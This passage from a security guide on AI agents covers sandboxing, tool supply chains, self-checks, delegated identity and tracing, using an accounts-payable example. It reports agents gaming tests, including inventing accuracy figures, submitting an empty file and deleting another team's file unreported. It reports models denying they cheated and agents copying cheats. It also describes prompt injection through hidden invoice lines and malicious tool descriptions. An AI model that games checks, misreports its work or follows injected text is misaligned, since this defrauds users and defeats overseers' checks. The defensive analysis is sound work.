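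Sandboxing does little to prevent harm that an agent causes through a permitted service. A payment tool in a perfect sandbox can still send money to the wrong account, because the transfer happens at the bank, outside the sandbox. Limits on the tool's arguments have to cover that case.

Outbound limits work best as an allow list of destinations, enforced by a network gateway outside the sandbox. The accounts-payable agent needs to reach only the bank, the ledger and the mail server, so the gateway can block everything else. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that in October 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, recommended limiting agents' privileges and controlling their network destinations.

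Such a list fails if an approved destination accepts material from anyone. An agent that may contact a public file-sharing site can upload a stolen document to an attacker's folder there, and the gateway will allow it because the address is approved. Even a search query can contain a secret. The list must therefore be short, and where a broad service is unavoidable, the gateway should also restrict the account and the type of request. The limits must also cover subagents, since a browser subagent sent the data in the Antigravity attack.

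Rollback has to be set up before the call runs. The harness can save a copy of files before the agent edits them, and a deletion tool can move records to a holding area for 30 days. For actions in other people's systems, the practical method is to delay them. A payment held until evening can be cancelled before then without anyone's cooperation, but recovering one that has arrived depends on the recipient's bank. Developers should also test the rollback procedure, because an agent may have changed several systems by the time anyone notices, and restoring only one can leave a ledger that doesn't match the bank's records.

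### Can the tools themselves be trusted?

All these checks depend on tools doing what their names suggest. Many agents get outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Each tool comes with a description, which the harness puts in the prompt to guide when the model uses the tool. Whoever writes the description can therefore influence the agent before it calls the tool. For example, a currency converter's description could include an instruction to send it the full ledger "to select the correct rate".

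An agent may call a malicious tool because it resembles a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved tools that seemed relevant to the task and had names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. They doubt that a person could have told them apart without already knowing which were trusted. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the success rate fell to zero.

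This is good evidence for an allow list, on which an organisation names each approved tool and its publisher. Version pinning and signed manifests help keep the list accurate. Version pinning fixes the exact release, so a publisher cannot change a tool's behaviour after the organisation reviews it. The harness can enforce this by storing a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the tool's code and description, and refusing to load the tool if the value changes. A signed manifest is a file listing a tool's name, description, arguments and hash, with a digital signature that shows who published it.

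A signature proves where software came from, but signed software can still be harmful, as the compromise of Amazon Q Developer showed. Programmers can install Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, as an extension to their editor. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process shipped it in version 1.84.0. The code included a prompt telling the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running, and AWS replaced the release.

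A signature check would not have helped, because the malicious version was an official release. Pinning would have protected users who stayed on the previous version until someone had examined the new one, but that delay also holds back urgent security fixes. Least privilege in AWS's own build system failed first, followed by pre-release code review. On a user's machine, a sandbox without access to personal files or cloud credentials could have contained the damage if the malicious code had worked.

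### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, whose preliminary report mentions one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool in June. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the engineer wanted an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular tool among software engineers. Binance replaced the computer and reset the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

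In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. The malware replaced a genuine development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. More than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left five wallets within four minutes. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the thieves were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft.

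Supply-chain controls would have helped with the early steps. A company allow list could have kept the tampered installer off the first computer, and a hash check might have exposed the replaced tool on the second. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that a disposable virtual machine for the coding test would have removed "the entire attack". That is plausible for the fake interview, but the engineer would have had to use the virtual machine for a test he was probably hiding from his employer.

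The public evidence does not show which control on the AI tool failed, what the tool could do, whose permissions it used or whether anyone had to approve its actions. Makhana Mornings points out that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. Segal considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the only new element of the theft, and lists an overly broad deployment permission among the conventional ones.

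More is known about the last step of the theft. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some funds in wallets that can pay out without a person's approval, so that customers get their money quickly. Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. A check inside an agent's harness would not have stopped them, because the request came from a script with valid credentials.

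A limit on total withdrawals per hour, enforced by the signing service, could have reduced the loss. Binance would have had to set it high enough for a busy day, but about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, so even a high limit might have left less to recover. However, attackers who can deploy code to the signing service may also be able to remove its limits, so the limit would need to be in a separate system that wallet developers cannot change alone.

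## Can an agent's checks on its own work be relied on?

A tool call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The agent can catch some of these mistakes during self-evaluation. Self-evaluation often improves the agent's work, but it is a poor security control unless something outside the agent supplies the evidence and enforces the verdict.

### Four ways to check a result

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has just scheduled a payment to Harlow Paper. The company could check it in four ways:

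- Reflection and retry: the agent rereads its record of the task, notes what went wrong and tries again.
- A critic prompt: the harness gives the same model a new instruction, such as "find any mistakes in this payment", usually in the same conversation.
- A separate judge: another model, or the same model in a new session, receives the request and the result and returns a verdict.
- An external test: ordinary software compares the payment with data the agent did not produce, such as the company's register of supplier accounts.

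Only the external test works without a model's judgement.

### What models can correct in their own work

Reflexion, a 2023 method, helped make reflection a standard part of agent design. Su and colleagues describe the agent as evaluating its earlier failures and writing itself new prompts for the next attempt. This loop can also reinforce errors, as with a customer service agent that learned to issue unwarranted refunds.

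Early studies of self-correction were discouraging. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarises two of them. Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make the answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no successful self-correction based on a prompted model's own feedback, except in tasks unusually well suited to it. Both findings are compatible with Reflexion's gains in settings where the environment reports success or failure, because a failed test gives the agent new information.

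Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they do not use it. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and compared how often the model reached the right answer. If *P*ᵤ is the success rate for the user's error and *P*ₘ the rate for the model's own, then

blind spot = 1 − *P*ₘ / *P*ᵤ

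Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, models were on average 64.5 per cent less likely to recover from their own errors than from the user's. A model with this blind spot that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors, for example, would recover from only 28.4 per cent of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors but did not use it.

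Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which seldom show anyone correcting a mistake halfway through an answer. Reasoning models are trained on many such corrections, so the blind spot is probably smaller in today's agents. But the main experiment used artificial errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

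Song tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the session that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Twice, in that session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
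| Fresh session, with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score combining both columns, a fresh session given only the work clearly beat a second review in the old session, but it did not clearly beat a single review there. It would have done so if Song had not excluded one run whose records could not be verified. The larger problem for security is that every kind of review missed more than 70 per cent of the errors. Current models may do better, but a company should measure this before relying on their reviews.

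Despite these results, a judge sometimes needs to see the original request. Many of the errors in Song's study, such as bugs and contradictions, were visible in the work itself, but a judge cannot tell whether a payment serves the clerk's purpose without knowing what the clerk asked for.

### Why a self-check is weak against an attack

Honest mistakes are the easier case. An attacker adds three problems.

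When an agent checks its own work, it uses the same context that led to any mistakes. If it missed a standing instruction because the instruction was buried in a long conversation, it can easily miss it again.

The attacker's text may also reach the checker, so the attacker can include a claim meant to mislead it, such as "the finance department has already verified this change".

Finally, the agent may be able to influence the score that decides whether it has succeeded. Exploiting the check instead of doing the task is called reward hacking, and it is closely related to the specification gaming described earlier. In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. Without any outside attack, the agent read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then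 invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file, which passed every automated check.

Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, Thaman found such exploits in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs. The rate rose sharply in chains of five steps, where the fifth step was the first that the grader checked against criteria hidden from the agent, so the agent could no longer confirm its own success. The rate also rose on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase from 0 to 1.8 per cent was too small to be conclusive alone, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

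Asking an agent whether it followed the rules does not help much. Where Thaman could read the models' reasoning, they explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits, typically on the grounds that the shortcut was efficient. A model that considers a shortcut sensible may well approve it on review. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

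Forbidding cheating works better, but models can still ignore the instruction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 records. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned of automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more under it. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system, which evaluators might find harder to notice.

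### How often current agents cheat

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

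| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Small differences mean little, because 25 scenarios leave wide margins of error. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The rates also depend on how many loopholes the scenarios offer, so a company should not expect the same percentage in its own work. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

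In one run, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check of the free space would have passed, so a useful check would also have needed to confirm that every file in use was still there.

A model that resists injection may still cheat. Opus 5 did very well in the injection tests described earlier, yet it cheated in about one run in seven here. The newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's best, but were among the strongest in Gray Swan's own test of indirect injection. So a buyer needs both results, and important work needs an outside check even when the model's cheating rate is low.

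### Can a separate judge do better?

A judge model can catch things that fixed rules miss, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a judge model highly effective at recognising unambiguous cheating in programming tasks, while tests that the agent had never seen added very little. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both judge models and human inspection can be unreliable, and builds tasks with deliberate loopholes so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

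These positions are compatible. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code, or edits the test file, leaves evidence that a judge can read. A payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment, so the judge needs something to compare it with. Tsui made judging easier by giving the judge the correct answer to each problem. Three models from different developers then agreed on 95.0 per cent of 238 cases.

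An attacker can also try to mislead the judge through the text it assesses, as Nasr and colleagues did with injection classifiers. Judges can be biased even without an attack. Song cites research showing that models rate their own output above comparable text from other sources.

### When two models fail together

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend that a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. They advise requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones.

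Checking a task before it runs is a good use of a second model because the question is narrow, the task can be compared with a written policy, and the agent may not yet have read any outside text. Approval by several agents is harder to evaluate because its value depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The guidance warns that one compromised agent can exploit the trust and consensus mechanisms that connect it to others.

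The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of bad payments, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. At *ρ* = 0 the misses are unrelated, and at *ρ* = 1 both checkers miss exactly the same payments. The probability that both miss a bad payment is

*P*(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 10 per cent, one checker alone lets through 100 of every 1,000 bad payments. These illustrative figures show what a second one adds:

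| Correlation *ρ* | Bad payments that pass both checkers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches fewer than half of the bad payments that the first one missed. A much cruder rule that misses 30 per cent of bad payments could do better. If its misses are independent of the model's, only 30 in 1,000 bad payments get past both. A company can estimate the overlap for its own checkers by running them on a set of known bad results and counting how many both miss.

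Two models tend to fail together if they have similar training, read the same documents or lack the same fact. Using models from different developers addresses only the similar training. An attacker who chooses the input makes joint failure more likely, because one well-written false statement can deceive every model that reads it. The models' failures may therefore be much more correlated under attack than in an ordinary test.

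Agents can also copy cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. The figure was 34 per cent when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

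Other agents may still be able to read a cheat after a reviewer rejects it. The harness should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record and keep a copy that only investigators can see. Checkers should also give their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

### Checking the real end state

The most dependable check ignores the agent's account and examines what has actually changed. For a payment, software outside the agent asks the bank what it is about to send and compares the answer with records that the agent cannot edit:

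```
payments = bank.scheduled(invoice = "4417")

pass only if
    count(payments) == 1
    and payments[0].account == register["Harlow Paper"].account
    and payments[0].amount == purchase_order.amount
```

The count catches duplicate payments. If the bank does not reply or a field is missing, the check has to fail, which engineers call failing closed. The Australian Signals Directorate advises confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against more than one source.

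A check that runs after a payment goes out can only raise an alarm, so the company should hold the payment until it passes the check. For a database change, the software can inspect a trial copy before anyone makes the change permanent.

Tests and success criteria must be out of the agent's reach. In Thaman's benchmark, the final grader runs outside the sandbox and recalculates the expected results, but the ordinary setup left checking scripts and other useful files where the agent could read them, as public benchmarks often do. Thaman then protected those files, reduced access to other files, verified each step explicitly, varied the intermediate results and made the format checks strict. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, at 83.2 and 82.8 per cent. Protecting the checks was the most effective single measure.

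That is an unusually favorable trade-off for a security control, though Thaman expects the control to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. It also suits the coding tasks better than many office jobs, because software can check a total by recalculating it but has no comparable way to check whether a reply to a customer was fair.

Where a judge model is necessary, the harness can reduce what an attacker gains from misleading it. The judge should run in a new session with the original request, the policy and the recorded end state, but without the agent's explanation. It needs no tools, and the harness can limit its answers to approve, reject or unsure, so that a hijacked judge can only give a wrong verdict. The judge should receive outside text only if the decision depends on it.

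Retries need a limit because each one is another chance to get past the checker. If the checker wrongly accepts a bad result 10 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that it accepts at least one of five bad results. Detailed feedback makes this worse by showing the agent what to change. The harness could allow two or three attempts for ordinary mistakes and none after a failed security check.

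When checks disagree, the harness should stop the task and give a person each result and its evidence. It should not use a majority vote, because two models that read the same false document could outvote the one check that used an independent record. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants agents to stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain, and wants designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve.

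Using two checkers increases false alarms. If each flags 5 per cent of honest payments by mistake and their errors are unrelated, nearly 10 per cent of honest payments go to a clerk. A company that sends clerks too many honest payments will recreate the approval fatigue described earlier. Exact comparisons of account numbers and amounts produce fewer false alarms than a model's opinion, so most checks should be of this kind.

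### A payment that matches its invoice

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has taken the account number from the hidden line in Harlow Paper's invoice, and the payment is due for release that evening. When the agent checks its work, the supplier's name, the amount and the account number on the payment all match the invoice, so it reports that the payment is correct.

A critic prompt would probably give the same answer, since it uses the same conversation. A judge model from another developer might also agree if the harness gave it only the payment and the invoice. Each check would compare the two accurately, but the attacker wrote the invoice. Three approvals add almost no assurance when they all rely on that document.

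The external test compares the payment with the supplier register and fails because the account numbers don't match. The harness keeps the payment on hold and shows a clerk both numbers and where each came from. The clerk checks with Harlow Paper, then either updates the register so that the software can rerun the test, or cancels the payment.

The test works only if the agent cannot edit the register, because a false payment would match an altered record. The register should also keep the old number and the date of any change. The software can then hold the first payment to a recently changed account, even when all the numbers match.

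## Whose identity and authority does an agent act under?

A service that receives a request from an agent has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). Both are harder with an agent because each request involves two parties, the program that sends it and the person that program is working for.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The company that runs the accounts-payable agent has three options. The agent can log in as the clerk, use a service account (an account for programs) that it shares with other software, or have its own identity and receive authority from the clerk for each task.

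The quickest option is to let the agent use the clerk's login. According to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The agent can then do everything the employee can, even if the task needs only a fraction of that access. The records also attribute all of the agent's actions to the employee. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. If £1,240 goes from the clerk's account to a stranger's, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the clerk or the agent sent it, and an honest clerk may have no way to prove it was the agent.

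A shared service account keeps the clerk's password away from the agent, but the records no longer show who asked for what. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a very similar case in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). An invoice agent with broad write access follows an injected prompt, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. Programs often use such accounts with an API key, a fixed string they present to a service. NIST points out that the key does not prove identity, because it works for anyone who finds it in a configuration file or log.

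With the third option, the agent has some rights of its own and exercises others on behalf of a user, and its credentials name both parties. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers this to impersonation for anything beyond simple operations. For the accounts-payable agent, the options compare as follows:

| | Clerk's login | Shared service account | Own identity, delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
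| What the agent can do | Everything the clerk can | Everything that any program on the account needs | What the task needs, within the clerk's rights |
| Who appears in the payment log | The clerk | The account | The clerk and the agent, with the task |
| Effect of withdrawing access | Locks out the clerk too | Stops every program on the account | Ends the agent's access for this task |

The last column holds only if someone has limited the delegated authority. An agent with its own identity and very broad rights can be as dangerous as one with a borrowed password.

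### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, described earlier, is a confused deputy because an attacker uses a compromised tool to make it alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and other agents came to trust its actions. The logs correctly named the agent as the one that took these actions, which delayed detection.

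The agent's identity was valid throughout. The systems checked what the agent was allowed to do and ignored whether the party behind the request was allowed to do it. A safer rule permits a delegated action only if it belongs to all three of these sets:

allowed = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the organisation lets this agent do for anyone, and *T* is what the task needs.

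In another scenario from the same guidance, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The three-part rule would block the deletion because it is not in *U*.

The rule works only if the system knows who is asking. In the procurement scenario, the compromised tool would need its own identity so that its requests did not carry the authority of the agent or a manager. Injected text is a harder problem because whoever wrote the hidden line in the invoice has no identity in the company's systems. The agent makes the resulting call on the clerk's behalf, so *U* is the clerk's own set of rights, which includes paying invoices.

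### A delegated call, step by step

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4417 from Harlow Paper, and the agent has a second agent read the invoice.

1. **Authentication.** The clerk signs in, and the agent separately proves its own identity. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, can issue the running agent a short-lived cryptographic identity, so the agent doesn't need a stored password.
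2. **Token.** An authorisation server issues a token, which is a signed digital pass. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, defines how programs obtain such tokens and present them to services.
3. **Hand-off.** The first agent exchanges its token for a narrower one that allows only reading invoice 4417, and the second agent uses that.
4. **Check at each call.** The payment service verifies the token's signature and expiry time, then compares the requested payment with what the token allows.
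5. **Revocation.** If the clerk cancels the task or the security team suspects fraud, the server withdraws the token and every token derived from it.

In simplified form, the first agent's token might contain:

```
user:      clerk 17
agent:     accounts-payable agent
task:      pay invoice 4417
allows:    read invoice 4417
           pay Harlow Paper, at most £1,240
use at:    invoice store, payment service
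expires:   10:15
```

Traditional OAuth tokens describe permissions coarsely, for example as a general right to make payments. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets permissions include details such as the payee and the maximum amount.

For agents that can do serious harm, the Coalition for Secure AI wants authentication to verify the agent's software as well as its name. The system compares the agent's code and model with a signed manifest and blocks high-impact actions if they do not match. Without this check, an attacker could replace the approved model and keep using the agent's credentials. The check does not detect prompt injection, because the code and model remain unchanged.

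The Coalition also recommends limiting the number of hand-offs and checking authority at each one, as well as at the final tool or database. A check made only at the start can go out of date. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using authorisation decisions it stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then call sensitive account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

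An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it, so an attacker who steals one can use it until it expires. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk by tying the token to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens.

Revocation may also not take effect immediately. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until 10:15. It can instead check every call with the authorisation server, but this adds a delay and stops all work if the server fails. A sensible compromise is to check with the server before each payment and rely on short expiry times for read-only calls.

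### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. It covers how to distinguish agents from people, authorise agents, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track the sources of their prompts and data. The candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE.

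Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They also ask how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembled from several sources. FIDES, described earlier, lets the user see the answer if they may read every source. This rule is a reasonable start, but a combined answer can be more sensitive than any of its parts.

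The project initially excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. For example, if Harlow Paper's own agent contacted the accounts-payable agent about a late payment, the project would not cover how to identify Harlow Paper's agent. For such cases, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests credentials that expire quickly and cautious defaults such as read-only access.

The concept paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, draws on them to argue that early agent projects are repeating old mistakes, including shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access. NIST considers existing standards a good foundation, though they will need to evolve. It concedes that agents working for consumers are harder to handle, because a business that receives a customer's login may be unable to tell whether the customer or an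 agent is using it.

That post promised a second one on principles for durable agent design, and Booth and three co-authors followed on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Neither post is a standard. The NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers only the concept paper and an online resource hub with a summary of the comments. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The NCCoE is still inviting comments.

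### Chains of agents

Delegation becomes harder to control when one agent passes work to another, which passes it to a third. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) includes delegated authority among the long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes a detailed answer for US federal agencies, where a delegation chain may run from one agency through a contractor to another agency.

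At the centre of the system is a Delegation Authority Service, which issues every token. An agent cannot sign its own. When agent *i* wants to delegate, it sends the service the next agent's name, the permissions it wants to pass on and a description of the subtask. If *σ*ᵢ is the set of permissions that agent *i* holds, the service signs the new token only if

*σ*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *σ*ᵢ

so authority can stay the same or shrink but never grow. Each token also contains a hash of the one before it. An investigator can follow these hashes from any action back to the person who started the chain, and a change to an earlier token would break the links.

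Patil defines seven properties that a chain should have and maps 20 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, to the system:

| Property | What it requires | Guarantee | Related SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Authority | No agent passes on more than it received | Deterministic | Account management (AC-2), access enforcement (AC-3), information flow (AC-4), separation of duties (AC-5), least privilege (AC-6) |
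| P2 Intent | Each subtask fits the original request | Probabilistic | Audit review (AU-6), insider threat (PM-25), system monitoring (SI-4) |
| P3 Policy | The original rules apply at every step | Deterministic | Remote access (AC-17), boundary protection (SC-7) |
| P4 Reconstruction | Investigators can recover the whole chain | Deterministic | Event logging (AU-2), audit content (AU-3), audit generation (AU-12) |
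| P5 Containment | Revocation limits further unauthorised actions | Deterministic | Continuous monitoring (CA-7), incident handling (IR-4) |
| P6 Calls | Agents make only listed calls | Deterministic | None |
| P7 Outputs | Agents return only listed types of output | Deterministic | None |
| The service and its protocol | Identify users, agents and tools, and encrypt messages | Not one of the seven | User identification (IA-2), outside users (IA-8), service identification (IA-9), external services (SA-9), confidential transmission (SC-8) |

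In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. An intake agent delegates record retrieval to a second agent and gives it read-only permission. The second agent tries to send data to an outside address, and P6 blocks the call because it isn't on the allowed list. The agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, which P7 blocks because only records, summaries and counts are allowed.

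#### How firm the guarantees are

Patil acknowledges that the deterministic properties depend on correct software. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, found no violations in about 2.7 million states. This is good evidence for the design, but it does not prove that the working code matches it.

P5 is also weaker than the word "deterministic" suggests. For high-risk tools, the service approves each call, so revocation takes effect at once. For medium-risk tools, the agent checks for revocation at intervals and may continue acting until the next check. For low-risk tools, nothing limits the agent after revocation until someone reviews the records.

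P2 is probabilistic because it has to interpret language. A filter first checks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate", then a small language model checks whether the subtask contradicts the original request. The system overrides a finding of contradiction if the subtask contains a harmless word such as "verify" and no forbidden one. This prevents false alarms, but an attacker can easily exploit it by avoiding the forbidden words and including a harmless one. When attackers carefully paraphrased malicious subtasks, P2 alone missed 20 of 23.

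Patil argues that no deterministic check could replace it, since the same words can describe an honest task or a harmful one. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean supporting the community or selling data to insurers. The example makes the argument persuasive but doesn't formally prove it.

#### Test results

Patil tested the system on 150 attacks and 366 legitimate scenarios. It blocked every attack without a false alarm and added about 20 milliseconds to each step. P6 alone caught 86.7 per cent of the attacks and P7 caught the rest, so the perfect score did not depend on P2. P2's own detection rate was 13.3 per cent with an off-the-shelf model. Patil gives 88.3 per cent for a version trained on 190 government examples, but that figure seems to come from tests on those examples, since 88.3 per cent of 150 is not a whole number.

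The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle real attacks. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and every attack involved a call or an output that the lists prohibited. The outputs were also already labelled by data type, which a real system would have to work out. The results show that the system enforces its lists, but not how often an attacker could do harm through calls and outputs that the lists allow.

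Fifty further tests ran pairs of chains together, and five were unsafe until the system could warn one chain about changes the other had made. In all five, both chains wrote to the same citizen records. A company could face the same problem if one agent updated a supplier's bank details while another was paying that supplier.

Patil calls the control mapping "immediately actionable", which is too generous. P6 and P7 were the only properties needed in the main test, but the mapping links neither to a control. Three controls depend on P2, the least reliable property. The mapping interprets separation of duties as requiring at least two agents for high-risk operations, but lists it under P1, which narrows one agent's authority without adding a second agent. It also cites PM-25 for insider threats, which NIST's catalogue covers under PM-12; PM-25 concerns personal data in testing, training and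 research. The mapping can help an agency start planning, but an auditor would need separate evidence for each control.

### What the payment agent's token can and cannot stop

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has its own identity and the token shown earlier, and it follows the hidden line in Harlow Paper's invoice. It first tries to change the supplier's bank details. The token doesn't allow this, so the supplier database rejects the request, even if the clerk is allowed to make the change. The rejection is also a useful warning, because an agent paying an invoice has no reason to edit a supplier's record.

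If the agent instead pays £1,240 to the account number in the hidden line, the payment goes through because the agent is genuine, the clerk did ask it to pay this invoice, and the payee's name and the amount match the token. SentinelAgent would probably allow it too. P6 checks which operation an agent calls but not the account number it supplies, a payment confirmation would be a permitted output, and "pay invoice 4417" matches the clerk's request. A valid identity shows who is acting and for whom, but not whether the user wanted the action.

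One reader of the August post commented that every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while the organisation still loses track of whether the work matches the original intent. Part of that gap can be closed by making the authorisation more specific. When the authorisation server issues the token, it can look up Harlow Paper's account in the supplier register and add the number:

```
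allows:    pay Harlow Paper, at most £1,240,
           to account 20458811
```

The payment service would then refuse the attacker's account. Like the earlier checks against the register, this one fails if someone has already altered the register.

Delegated identity also helps protect the register. The company can require one person to confirm a new bank account and another to request the first payment to it. With a shared service account, the payment service could not enforce this rule because both requests would come from that shared account. With delegated authority, it can compare the users named in the two tokens. It must compare users rather than agents because the same agent may have carried out both requests.

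## How are running agents monitored, stopped and investigated?

A payment log can show that the accounts-payable agent paid Harlow Paper on behalf of clerk 17, but not what the agent had read beforehand or whether its plan changed. An investigator needs both to explain a bad payment. Someone also has to notice the bad payment, preferably while the bank can still stop it.

### What a trace should contain

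A trace is the record of one task, from the user's request to the final result. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, wants organisations to be able to see what their agents are, what they can access, what they did and why. For an agent with four phases, a useful trace contains at least the following:

| Phase | What to record |
|---|---|
| Perception | Each source, its trust label and the exact text the model received |
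| Planning | The first plan, every revision and the inputs that arrived in between |
| Tool use | The tool, its arguments, the policy verdict, the result, and who approved the call |
| Self-evaluation | Each check, the evidence it used, its verdict and the number of retries |
| All phases | The user, the agent's identity, and the versions of the model, instructions, policy and tools |

Investigators need the text the model received more than they need the original file. Someone who opened Harlow Paper's invoice would not see the hidden line and might conclude that the agent had acted for no reason. For approvals, the trace should likewise include what the approver saw on the screen as well as the approver's name.

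An invented trace for the payment agent might read:

```
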